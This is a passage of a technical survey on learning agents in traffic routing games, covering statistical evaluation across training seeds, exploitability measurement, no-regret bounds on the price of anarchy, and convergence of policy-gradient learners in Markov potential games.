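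Nash equilibrium is less demanding, because it also allows threats that a controller would not want to carry out. Suppose both controllers cooperate for 99 rounds and plan to send 1/3 over each variable link in round 100. If one deviates before round 100, the other sends all its vehicles over both variable links for the rest of the game. The deviator's cost is then at least 0.875 per round. Deviating in round 99 lowers its cost by 0.031 in that round but raises it by at least 0.097 in round 100, so neither controller can gain by changing its plan alone. The total cost is only about 150.1. The threat is not credible, since a controller that reached round 100 after a deviation would do better to send fewer vehicles over the variable links, but the plans still form an exact Nash equilibrium of the 100-round game.

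Cooperation can also last if the controllers tolerate very small losses. With the simpler threat of returning to 1/3, the best deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and send 3/8 in the last. This reduces a controller's total cost of 75 by only 0.031, so full cooperation over all 100 rounds, at a social cost of 150, is within about 0.04% of being an equilibrium for each controller. An imperfect learner could easily miss a gain this small.

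To deviate only at the end, a controller would also have to identify the last round. The state in *Fighting for Routes* consists of the link flows, without the round number. A controller without memory therefore could not distinguish round 100 from round 50 if the flows were the same, but an LSTM could learn to count the rounds. The recurrent layer gives a controller more ways to punish deviations, but it can also let the controller detect when no rounds remain in which it could be punished.

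This does not mean that A3C would learn to cooperate. In the example with ten rounds left, sending 3/8 had an advantage of +0.031 because the rival did not react. If the rival responded by sending 1/3 for the other nine rounds, the advantage would be about −0.219, and the update would discourage the deviation. But the rival would first have to learn this response, and little reinforces it early in training. Punishing a deviation is useful mainly because it changes how the other controller learns, and the advantage omits this benefit because it measures only rewards within the current game. This favours the stage equilibrium, in line with Roman and Turrini's conclusion, but does not prove that learning must end there.

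One way to check for learned threats would be to stop training, make one controller send 3/8 over the variable links for a single round, and see whether the others then send more traffic there. Another would be to train controllers without the recurrent layer and with a constant state, so that they could not react to the past. Roman and Turrini report neither test.

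## What a cost curve from three training runs can show

With linear costs, the predicted cost for two selfish controllers is 155.6, and the social optimum is 150. An experiment can distinguish these values only if its results vary little between training runs. Even then, a cost of 155.6 does not prove that the controllers are in equilibrium.

### How many runs

The average over a few seeds is an estimate of the average over all possible seeds. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty: if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual formula for n runs,

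mean ± t · s/√n,

where s is the sample standard deviation, a measure of the spread between runs. The multiplier t is larger for small n because a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the mean falls exactly on 155.6, the interval excludes 150 only when s is below the limit in the last column.

| Runs | t | Interval on either side of the mean | Largest s that separates 155.6 from 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
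| 3 | 4.303 | 2.5 s | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.24 s | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 s | 7.8 |
| 40 | 2.023 | 0.32 s | 17.4 |

*Fighting for Routes* averages three runs, while a later experiment with 100 simpler learners on the same kind of network uses 40.

It is easier to rule out the optimum of 150 than to confirm the predicted average of 155.6. With three runs and s = 2, the interval runs from 150.6 to 160.5, which excludes the optimum but still allows a wide range of averages. Three runs could show that the true average is within 1 of the prediction only if s were below 0.4.

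The mean will also rarely equal the prediction exactly, so a planned experiment needs some margin. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, uses a standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two sets of runs. Each set needs about 16 · (σ/Δ)² runs, where σ is the true standard deviation. If σ is 5.6, distinguishing two controllers from one takes 16 runs of each, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. Comparing one set with an exactly calculated number such as 150 takes about half as many runs as each set needs above, because only the set's mean is uncertain, plus one or two more because σ has to be estimated.

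Small groups of runs can differ significantly by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and found significantly different learning curves (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also found a significant difference between two sets of five runs of the same program. Chance can also make results look too consistent. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds. The interval typically extended about 40% of the mean score on either side with three seeds and 22% with five. In two environments, however, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. Routing costs have less room to vary than these scores, but the difference to detect is less than 4%.

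The formula with t assumes that results are roughly normally distributed. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed runs, with repetition, and records how much their means vary. It works badly for three runs. One new sample in 27 consists of the lowest run three times, and another one in 27 consists of the highest run three times. Both shares are more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval reaches from the lowest run to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap for fewer than 20 runs.

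Only more runs can make rare failures more likely to show up. In one example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a standard algorithm fails badly in about 5% of runs, so the chance of seeing no failure is about 60% with ten runs and 86% with three. According to the same paper, five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few if the distribution is very skewed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that three to ten runs were the norm.

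An average can also hide differences between runs. Three runs that end at 150, 155.6 and 161.1 average 155.6, although one reached the social optimum and another did worse than equilibrium. Plotting each run separately would show this spread. A tolerance interval would too, because it estimates the range that contains, for example, 90% of all runs, and it does not shrink to zero width as more runs are added.

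Multi-agent research papers often omit measures of uncertainty. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on learners that share a goal and found no proper measure of uncertainty in a third of them. It proposed a default of ten runs with 95% intervals. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 newer papers and found a measure of spread in 31%, compared with 33.8% of earlier papers.

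Gorsane and colleagues, who limit their advice to cooperative learners, propose scoring the best joint policy found at any point in training. Scoring a routing game this way would be wrong if the aim is to test for selfish equilibrium, because picking the moment with the lowest total cost favours moments when the controllers happened to cooperate. Averaging the final training episodes, which Agarwal and colleagues call relatively safe, avoids this bias.

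Using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison can sometimes give a more precise estimate from the same number of runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government with and without a basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039 on the Gini scale. Comparing runs seed by seed gave an interval from −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the two groups as unrelated gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing helps only when results from the same seed tend to rise and fall together. That may not hold when comparing one controller with two, because the second learner changes travel times from the start.

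### The same cost without equilibrium

Suppose enough runs have established that the total cost is 155.6. On Pigou's network, the social cost is 1 − X + X², where X is the total flow on the variable link. This cost does not depend on who sends the flow, and it is the same for X and 1 − X.

Exploitability does depend on each controller's flow. If controller r sends x_r over the variable link and its rival sends x_s, controller r's cost is 1/2 − x_r · (1 − x_r − x_s). The best reply is (1 − x_s)/2, and any other choice costs the square of its distance from that reply:

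saving from deviating = (x_r − (1 − x_s)/2)².

On Braess's network, each controller makes this choice twice per round. The results below are for 100 rounds with the rival's flows held constant.

| Flows on each variable link | Total cost | Each controller's cost | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1/3 (equilibrium) | 155.6 | 77.8 and 77.8 | 0 |
| 1/2 and 1/6 | 155.6 | 66.7 and 88.9 | 1.4 |
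| 1/6 and 1/6 | 155.6 | 77.8 and 77.8 | 12.5 |
| 1/4 and 1/4 (optimum) | 150 | 75 and 75 | 3.1 |

Reporting each controller's cost would reveal the unequal split, but not the case where two controllers each send only 1/6. Their total and individual costs exactly match those at equilibrium, even though either controller could cut its own cost by 16%. Reporting the route shares would show whether the controllers had reached equilibrium.

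Low exploitability alone does not show that total cost is near its equilibrium value. At the social optimum, a controller that deviates saves only about 4% of its cost. Game theorists call play an ε-equilibrium if no player can save more than ε by deviating alone, so the social optimum qualifies when ε is 5% of a player's cost. A stricter limit still allows a wide range of total costs. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, trained electricity generators to bid in a simulated market and reported that none could raise its profit by more than 1.266%. If neither of two equal controllers on Braess's network could cut its cost by more than that percentage, their total cost could still be anywhere from about 151 to 164. A test of the prediction therefore needs both the cost and the exploitability.

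### Cost added by exploration

With linear costs, exploration adds the variance of the flow on each variable link to the social cost of each round. If the total flow on each of the two links has a standard deviation of τ, this adds 200τ² over 100 rounds. With two controllers whose average flows are socially optimal, the total social cost would be 150 + 200τ², which reaches 155.6 at τ = 1/6 (about 0.17). If the controllers' flows vary independently, a standard deviation of about 0.12 in each, around an average of 0.25, is enough to produce that total.

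Exploration can also lower the cost. Suppose both controllers have learned the equilibrium, which puts two thirds of their vehicles on each variable link, but always divide a tenth of their vehicles evenly to explore. The share on each variable link is then 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · 1/2 = 0.65, and the total cost falls from 155.6 to 154.5. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) distinguishes the learned strategy from the strategy actually played, which includes exploration.

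The remedy is to evaluate the trained controllers with exploration switched off and report that cost beside the training curve. With linear costs, a controller's best reply depends only on its rival's average flow, so removing the rival's random variation doesn't change it. With quadratic costs, random variation in the rival's flow on a link makes that link slower on average, so the controller learns to send less traffic there. When the variation stops, the controller's policy may no longer be a best reply.

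### Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent

The formula above covers rivals that send the same flow in every round. Rivals that react to past flows, as the controllers in *Fighting for Routes* could, require a search over whole 100-round strategies. A frozen rival no longer learns but can still retaliate, so the saving may be far below the 3.1 in the table.

Xu and colleagues warn that flat training curves do not establish equilibrium, and they set out a procedure for such cases:

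1. Freeze every other learner's policy and switch off its exploration.
2. Retrain the remaining learner against them, from several random starts, and keep the best result.
3. Evaluate the old and the new policy on the same random draws and record the gain.
4. Repeat this for each learner and report the largest gain.

Some researchers add up the gains instead and call the sum NashConv. At the social optimum in the table, NashConv would be 6.2, twice the exploitability.

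The test can refute equilibrium more easily than confirm it. In a two-player contest in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained opponents beat frozen independent learners 96% of the time from one side and 91% from the other, so those learners were far from equilibrium. Failing to find a gain is much weaker evidence that learners are at equilibrium, because a better search might have found one. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats its measured gains as a heuristic that cannot certify even an approximate equilibrium.

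*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used games with known answers to measure how much a search can miss. In two small games, its neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the true value, but they found only 69% against a very simple poker strategy that always calls. The paper also tested policies trained with A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm that Roman and Turrini used. In both small games, these policies were slightly more exploitable than random play. This result may not carry over to routing, because those games involve hidden information and directly opposed interests, but it is a reason not to assume equilibrium when an actor-critic curve goes flat.

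Using several search methods reduces the risk of missing a better response. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains two responses with different algorithms, computes a third from value estimates and keeps the strongest, but still reports the result as a lower bound. Testing the search on a problem with a known answer shows how small a gain it can detect. When Xu and colleagues ran such a test in a simpler market, their method fell 3.26% short of the best possible profit. That shortfall is larger than the 1.266% they later report as the maximum exploitability, so the true figure could be a few percent. Braess's network allows an easy test against a rival that always sends 1/4 over each variable link, where a good search should find a saving close to 3.1.

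### Last policy, average policy and average cost

"Convergence" can refer to the policies in the last round, the average of the policies over time, or the average cost, and these can disagree. Suppose two controllers both send 1/6 over each variable link in odd rounds and 1/2 in even rounds. Their average flows are 1/3 each, which are the equilibrium flows, but in every round either controller could reduce its cost by deviating, by 16% or 12.5% depending on the round. The average total cost is 177.8, compared with 155.6 if they used the average flows in every round.

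If the controllers instead swap flows every round, with one sending 1/2 while the other sends 1/6, the total flow never changes. The total cost is 155.6 in every round, and each controller's average cost is 77.8. The learning curves for the total cost and for each controller's cost averaged over pairs of rounds would be flat at the predicted values, even though the policies never converge.

Averaging strategies can also turn equilibrium play into play that is not in equilibrium. Michou and colleagues note that, in congestion games, low average exploitability over a run does not guarantee low exploitability for the averaged strategies. Suppose two vehicles of half a unit each travel on Pigou's network. They are in equilibrium whenever they take different links, so if they swap links every round, exploitability is zero throughout. But under their averaged strategies, each vehicle chooses its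 link by an independent coin toss. Each vehicle's expected travel time is then 7/8, which it could reduce to 3/4 by always taking the variable link.

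## Learners with vanishing regret

Some learning algorithms come with a guarantee about cost that holds however the other players behave. It limits the player's regret, meaning how much more the player paid than it would have paid with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If player i paid c_i(t) in round t and a fixed choice a would have cost c_i(a, t), its regret per round after T rounds is

R_i = (1/T) · [Σ_t c_i(t) − min_a Σ_t c_i(a, t)].

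Suppose the north road takes 20, 40 and 30 minutes on three days, and the south road takes 30, 30 and 45. A driver who goes south, north and north spends 100 minutes. Going north every day would have taken 90 minutes and going south every day 105, so the driver's total regret is 10 minutes, or about 3.3 a day. A driver who picked the faster road each day would spend 80 minutes and have a total regret of −10, because regret compares the driver's time only with that of taking the same road every day.

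An algorithm has vanishing regret if R_i falls to zero or below as T grows, for every possible sequence of travel times. Exponential weighting is a simple example. The learner gives each route a weight, multiplies that weight after every round by e^(−η · travel time), and picks routes at random in proportion to their weights. According to *Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010), a learner with a suitable step size η needs on the order of (log m)/ε² rounds to reduce its regret to ε on m parallel links.

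The regret comparison keeps the other players' past choices fixed, even if a different choice by the learner would have changed them. It therefore leaves out any punishment that a deviation would trigger. On the linear Braess network, two controllers that cooperate under threat of punishment and keep to the social optimum each have a regret of 0.031 per round, which is the saving they pass up by not deviating, so controllers with vanishing regret cannot sustain this cooperation.

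### Very many small drivers

On Pigou's network, low regret forces small drivers towards equilibrium. When a share x of them takes the variable link, the average travel time is x² + 1 − x. The variable link takes x, which is never more than the constant link's 1, so it is the best fixed choice. The drivers' average regret for the round is therefore

x² + 1 − x − x = (1 − x)².

If this averages 0.01 over many rounds, x is below 0.68 in at most a tenth of them. If all drivers switch links together every round, their average regret is 1/2.

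Blum and colleagues prove a similar result for any network. Once every driver's regret is low enough, the average travel time on all but a fraction ε of days is within ε of what drivers would spend on the fastest routes at that day's travel times. The drivers can use different algorithms and need not know what the others are doing. The theorem cannot cover every day, because learners with low regret may still try a bad route occasionally, and many may do so on the same day.

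The regret has to be very low. For m links with travel times between 0 and 1, the proof needs regret of the order of

ε⁴ / (s·m⁴ + s²·n²),

where s is the steepest slope of any link's cost function and n is the longest possible travel time of a route. Halving ε requires 16 times less regret, and an algorithm whose regret shrinks with the square root of time needs 256 times as many rounds to get there. Blum and colleagues suspect that this rate is too pessimistic.

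The proof is difficult because regret compares a driver with the best single route over all days, while equilibrium compares the driver with the best route on each day. The two comparisons could give very different results if travel times swung back and forth, so the proof rules out large swings in four steps.

1. A link is slow on the days when many drivers use it. Drivers therefore spend at least as much time on it as they would if the same total traffic met its average travel time.
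2. At the recorded travel times, drivers could have avoided this excess by dividing themselves among the routes in the same average proportions every day. No fixed mixture of routes beats the best fixed route, so the excess, added over all links, is at most the drivers' average regret.
3. The excess on a link is the covariance between its traffic and its travel time. If the cost function has slope at most s, the travel time's mean squared distance from its value at the average flow is at most s times the excess. Low regret therefore means nearly constant travel times.
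4. When travel times barely change, the best route in hindsight is almost the best route on most days, so drivers with low regret are close to equilibrium on those days.

Step 3 fails if travel times can jump. Blum and colleagues give an example with two links. The first takes time 0 until it carries more than 1/3 of the traffic, and then takes time 1. The second does the same with a threshold of 2/3. The equilibrium splits the traffic exactly 1/3 to 2/3, and all travel times are 0. Learners sometimes overload one link and sometimes the other, so each link takes time 1 on about half the days. No fixed choice of link would have been much better, so regret is low, but the social cost is at least 1/3 every day.

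The 4/3 bound for linear costs survives without any convergence. Its proof used equilibrium only once, to show that moving the traffic to the optimal routes g would not save time at the current travel times. Drivers with an average regret of at most ε satisfy the same inequality on average over the rounds, with ε added:

average of C(f) ≤ ε + average of Σ_e c_e(f_e)·g_e.

The remaining steps hold for every flow, so the average social cost is at most (4/3) · (C(g) + ε). Blum and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a wide range of curved cost functions, replacing 4/3 with the price-of-anarchy bound for each class of functions.

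### A cost bound for individual vehicles

With a finite number of vehicles, low regret no longer implies that play is near equilibrium on most days, but it still limits the cost. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, isolates the property of the game that makes this work. Let s be the routes that all vehicles take in some round and s* their routes in the social optimum. If vehicle i alone switched to its optimal route, it would have travel time C_i(s*_i, s_−i). The game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ above 0 and μ below 1, if for every s and s*

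Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

Now suppose the vehicles play T rounds and vehicle i has regret R_i per round.

1. Always taking the optimal route is one of the fixed choices in the definition of regret. Vehicle i's average travel time is therefore at most the average of C_i(s*_i, s_−i) plus R_i.
2. Adding this up over all vehicles, the average social cost is at most the average of Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) plus Σ_i R_i.
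3. The smoothness inequality holds in every round, whether or not play is in equilibrium. The average social cost is therefore at most λ · C(s*) + μ · (average social cost) + Σ_i R_i.
4. Subtracting the μ term from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ gives

average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + (Σ_i R_i)/(1 − μ).

With linear costs, the constants come from an inequality that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² for all nonnegative integers y and z. Suppose a link has travel time ax + b when x vehicles use it, and that z vehicles use it now and y use it in the optimum. A vehicle that switched to this link while the others kept their routes would find at most z + 1 vehicles there, including itself, so the link adds at most y · (a(z + 1) + b) to the left side of the smoothness condition. By the inequality, this is at most 5/3 of the link's total travel time in the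 optimum plus 1/3 of its total now. Summing over all links gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so λ/(1 − μ) = 5/2.

Each step of the argument holds with equality for the four vehicles on the triangle. When all of them go through the third corner, the social cost is 10. If each in turn switched alone to its direct link, their travel times would be 3, 3, 2 and 2, which also add up to 10. The right side is (5/3) · 4 + (1/3) · 10 = 10.

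Play can cycle forever even when every vehicle has low regret, as another of Roughgarden's examples shows. Four vehicles choose among six parallel links, numbered 0 to 5, and the travel time on each link equals the number of vehicles on it. In each round they use either the three even links or the three odd ones, with two vehicles on one link and one on each of the others. They cycle through all such arrangements, using each equally often. Each vehicle's average travel time is 3/2. A vehicle that always used the same link would share it with an average of 0.5 other vehicles, so its average travel time would also be 3/2, and every vehicle therefore has zero regret. Yet three links are empty in every round, and either of the two vehicles sharing a link could halve its travel time by moving to an empty one.

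The total cost here is 6 per round, compared with 4 at every pure equilibrium, where the vehicles choose their links without randomising. The smoothness bound of 5/2 would allow a total of 10, but it is only an upper limit. Pure equilibria don't reliably predict the total either. On parallel links with linear costs, the total at the worst pure equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, while these vehicles have no regret and their total is 3/2 of the optimum.

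How far such play can depart from equilibrium depends on the number and size of the players. Monnot and Piliouras (2017), in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, show that in games between two players with two choices each, the worst average cost under vanishing regret is at most twice that of the worst Nash equilibrium. If one player has a third choice, the ratio has no upper limit. However, many of the games they generated at random had no gap, and large gaps were rare. They also prove that in congestion games the gap closes as the vehicles become smaller and more numerous, and play concentrates near the user equilibrium.

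### Controllers with divisible shares

The same four steps work for controllers, with a fixed division of traffic as the choice in hindsight, but the constants are worse. Suppose a link has travel time aX + b, where X is the total traffic on it. Controller r contributes x_r of that traffic, and in the optimum would contribute y_r out of a total of Y. If r alone switched to its optimal division, the total travel time of its traffic on this link would be y_r · (a(X − x_r + y_r) + b). Over all controllers, the sum is at most a(XY + Y²) + bY. Since XY ≤ μX² + Y²/(4μ), the game is smooth with λ = 1 + 1/(4μ), and the best choice of μ gives a bound of about 2.618 times the optimum. In equilibria of the same games, total travel time is at most 3/2 of the optimum.

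Roughgarden and Schoppmann close this gap for equilibria with local smoothness, which considers a tiny step towards the optimal division instead of a full switch to it. At an equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by taking such a step. With linear costs, their condition holds for λ = 1 and μ = 1/3, which bounds the price of anarchy by λ/(1 − μ) = 3/2.

Regret measures how much a learner would have saved by switching entirely to another fixed routing. Because a controller's cost is convex in its own flow, this saving is smaller than the slope of the cost at its current flow would predict. A learner can therefore have low regret even when a small step towards the other routing would be worthwhile. Learners that follow the slope of their own cost in suitably shrinking steps avoid this problem, because the standard proof of their regret guarantee bounds the predicted saving directly. The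 3/2 bound then applies to their average cost, plus a term that vanishes over time.

A much stronger result holds on the linear networks of the actor-critic experiment. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) proved in *On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games* that when Cournot firms face linear demand and all have vanishing regret, their average outputs converge to a Nash equilibrium and their average profits to the equilibrium profits. Controllers on Pigou's network with linear costs are mathematically equivalent to Cournot firms facing linear demand.

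A direct calculation also gives a rate. Controller r saves x_r · (1 − X) compared with using only the constant link, and in hindsight it could have sent the equilibrium amount, 1/(N + 1), over the variable link in every round. What it would have saved depends only on its rivals' average flow, because the formula is linear in their flows. Adding up the N regret conditions and simplifying gives

average of (X − N/(N + 1))² ≤ R_1 + … + R_N.

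As regret vanishes, the total flow on the variable link and the social cost must both be near their equilibrium values in most rounds. The same holds in both halves of the Braess network in *Fighting for Routes*, so with linear links, any two equal controllers with vanishing regret would end up at a total cost of 155.6 per 100 rounds. But to guarantee a total within 1 of 155.6, their regrets must add up to no more than about 0.0004 per round.

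A controller's own flow need not settle, even when its regret vanishes. If one controller sends 1/2 over each variable link while the other sends 1/6, and they swap amounts every round, each saves 1/9 per round on average. A constant 1/3 would have saved the same amount, so both have zero regret. If both instead send 1/6 in odd rounds and 1/2 in even rounds, each saves only 1/18 per round on average, so vanishing regret rules out this cycle.

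Selfish adjustment alone would not be enough for this result. Even-Dar and colleagues point out that players who switch to their best response can diverge in linear Cournot competition. The calculation above also requires linear costs. With quadratic link costs, the saving is not linear in the rivals' flows, so their average flows do not determine what a fixed choice would have saved.

### Dominated routes

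A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy is better whatever the other players do. For games with finitely many players, Piliouras and colleagues construct algorithms that have vanishing regret yet settle on outcomes made up entirely of strictly dominated strategies.

For example, suppose two vehicles choose between a north and a south road, each of which takes 10 minutes per vehicle on it. Each road also has a version with a detour that adds one minute. The vehicles take different roads and swap every round, and both always include the detour, so each trip takes 11 minutes. Their routes are dominated, because leaving out the detour would save a minute whatever the other vehicle did. But a vehicle that always took the plain north road would share it half the time and average 15 minutes, and the same is true of the south road. Both vehicles therefore have an average regret of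 −4 minutes per round, even though they choose a dominated route every time. Taking turns saves each of them 5 minutes on average compared with a fixed route, which is more than the minute lost to the detour.

*Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that projected gradient ascent, which shifts a player's probabilities step by step towards better payoffs, satisfies a condition stronger than the ordinary regret condition. Piliouras and colleagues find that players can still use dominated strategies when this stronger condition holds.

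The objection is a valid criticism of regret as a description of behaviour, but the cost bound still holds because the four steps never assume that players avoid dominated routes. In the example, the two vehicles spend 22 minutes per round, while the optimum is 20 and the bound is 50. Not all algorithms with vanishing regret behave this way. Under exponential weighting, the weight of a route with the detour, relative to the same route without it, shrinks by a factor of e^(−η) every round, so a learner that sees the travel times of all routes soon stops using the detour. With very many tiny drivers, the theorem of Blum and colleagues allows dominated choices that add much travel time only among a small share of the drivers or on a small share of days.

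### Patient travellers

Most regret guarantees are for algorithms that assume nothing about travel times. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) instead models travellers who hold beliefs about the delays on each road, update them by Bayes' rule, and choose routes to minimise their expected discounted travel time. Delays are random, and their distribution depends on the traffic. Travellers see only the delays on the roads they use, and newcomers with fresh beliefs replace those who leave. Trying an unfamiliar road may slow the current trip in exchange for information, so it is worthwhile only for travellers who care enough about later trips.

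Fudenberg and He prove that stationary flows, in which the overall use of each road stays constant from day to day, approach the user equilibrium as travellers become more patient and stay longer. Travellers' initial beliefs must put enough weight on every possible set of delays. With linear average delays, the total travel time is at most 4/3 times the sum of the optimal total and a learning error, the same bound as for drivers with low regret. The theorem does not establish that traffic would reach a stationary flow.

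In one example, commuters choose between road B, which always takes 1/2, and road A, which takes 1 with probability x and otherwise 0, where x is the share of commuters on A. Newcomers expect A to take 3/4 on average. If commuters weight each trip less than 1/3 as much as the one before it, nobody ever tries A, even though an empty A would take no time. As patience grows, x approaches the equilibrium value of 1/2. Total travel time is x² + (1 − x)/2, which is 1/2 at both x = 0 and x = 1/2, so commuters who learn the equilibrium are no better off than those who never try A. Total travel time is lowest at x = 1/4, where it is 7/16.

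### Deep reinforcement learners

None of these guarantees covers A3C or the other common deep reinforcement learning methods. These methods update the weights of a neural network, and no one has proved that the resulting choices have vanishing regret against every sequence of travel times.

For some methods, no such proof can exist. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it chooses between two routes and explores by picking one at random in 5% of rounds. An opponent who knew its estimates could set the travel time to 1 on the route with the higher estimate and 0 on the other in every round. The learner's travel time would average 0.975, while one of the two routes would have averaged at most 1/2, so its regret would never fall below 0.475 per round.

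Rivals in a routing game do not try to harm the learner in this way, and the theorems do not need a guarantee against opponents who do. Blum and colleagues require low regret only for the flows that actually occur, and Roughgarden's bound applies whenever joint play has low regret, whatever the reason. Researchers can therefore measure any learner's regret after a run, using each controller's division of traffic in every round to calculate the cost of the best fixed division against the others' recorded flows. For the linear runs in *Fighting for Routes*, a low measured regret would have explained the close match with the predicted cost, even if the controllers' policies had never converged.

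## Policy-gradient learners and learners with partial feedback

Vanishing regret limits learners' delays, but their policies may still cycle for ever. The policies converge to equilibrium under stricter conditions, mainly that learners change their behaviour in small steps and that the game has a potential function.

### Gradient steps and best responses on Pigou's network

With linear costs, controller r pays 1/N − x_r · (1 − X) when it sends x_r over the variable link and the total there is X. The slope of this cost, meaning the rate at which it changes as x_r rises, is X + x_r − 1. A gradient learner moves against the slope by a step of size η:

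new x_r = x_r − η · (X + x_r − 1).

Suppose all N controllers do this simultaneously. Adding up their updates shows that each round multiplies the distance between X and its equilibrium value, N/(N + 1), by 1 − η(N + 1). It also multiplies the difference between any two controllers' flows by 1 − η. Play therefore converges to equilibrium if

η < 2/(N + 1).

The limit is 2/3 for two controllers, 1/2 for three and 2/11 for ten. It falls as the number of controllers grows because they all react to the same gap. When the variable link has too little traffic, they all add some, and if their steps are large, their combined change overshoots.

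A controller's best response to the others' current flows is (1 − X + x_r)/2, which is a gradient step with η = 1/2. This step size is below the limit for two controllers, so simultaneous best responses converge. For three controllers it equals the limit, and the total flow oscillates around its equilibrium value without getting closer. If each controller sends 1/3, the best response is 1/6, and once each sends 1/6, the best response is 1/3 again. On the linear Braess network, the total travel time over 100 rounds of this cycle would be 175, compared with 162.5 at equilibrium. With more than three controllers, they can also alternate forever between sending all their vehicles and half of them over the variable link. If only one controller responds at a time, best responses converge because each one lowers the potential.

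### Markov potential games

The calculation treats each round separately. Learners that observe a state need a theory of Markov games, in which the state and the players' actions determine both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A player's value V_i is its expected total reward, with a reward t rounds ahead weighted by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ such that

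V_i(π_i, π_−i) − V_i(π′_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i, π_−i) − Φ(π′_i, π_−i)

from every starting state, whenever player i alone changes its policy from π′_i to π_i. Here π_−i stands for the other players' policies.

A game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game. In one of their examples, player A receives 2 in the first state and nothing in the second, and player B receives the reverse. The game stays in the same state if the players' actions match and switches if they differ. Actions never affect the current reward, so each state has a trivial potential. But in the first state A wants to match and B wants to differ, so no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, so this game cannot be one. However, if each state has a potential and actions do not affect the next state, the game is a Markov potential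 game.

In independent policy gradient, each player repeatedly shifts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own value, then adjusts them to keep them valid. The slope of a player's value with respect to its own policy equals that of the potential function Φ, so simultaneous steps by all players amount to one gradient step on Φ. If the steps are small enough, Φ rises every time, but it cannot rise forever, so at some point its slope must be nearly flat. With the others' policies fixed, each player faces a single-player problem in which a nearly flat slope implies a nearly best response, so the players are then near equilibrium.

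*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removes from the update a factor that slows learning in rarely visited states, and proves a bound that does not grow explicitly with the number of states. It also covers learners that estimate values from samples with a linear formula. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies natural policy gradient, which rescales the steps so that they do not become tiny when a probability is close to zero. The table shows how the required number of updates or samples grows as ε, the most any player could still save, shrinks.

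| Information | Growth | Effect of halving ε | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 1/ε² | 4 times as many | Leonardos and colleagues; Ding and colleagues |
| Exact values, natural gradient | 1/ε | 2 times as many | Sun and colleagues |
| Samples, separate probabilities for every state | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many | Leonardos and colleagues |
| Samples, linear approximation | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times as many | Ding and colleagues |

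The bounds of Leonardos and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues guarantee only that play is near equilibrium in some round of training, not necessarily the last. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the policies themselves converge, but without a rate. In a game with one state, its algorithm is exponential weighting. The proof assumes that the algorithm's resting points are isolated, which fails even for two vehicles of half a unit each on Pigou's network. If one vehicle always takes the variable link, the other's travel time is 1 on either link, so any way it mixes the two links gives an equilibrium.

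Small gradient steps do reach equilibrium in that example, but the social cost depends on the starting probabilities. If the vehicles initially take the constant link with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the second vehicle ends up always taking the variable link and the first takes the constant link 40% of the time, so the social cost is 0.9. If both start with the same probability, both end up always taking the variable link, and the social cost is 1. Leonardos and colleagues list the price of anarchy in Markov potential games as an open question.

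The convergence guarantee covers only very small step sizes. In a test by Leonardos and colleagues, eight players chose among four facilities and preferred crowded ones, but too much crowding moved the game to a state with lower rewards. The theorem allows a step size of about 0.00000001 for this game. All ten runs still reached the expected equilibrium with a step size thousands of times larger, 0.0001, but runs with 0.001 did not converge consistently.

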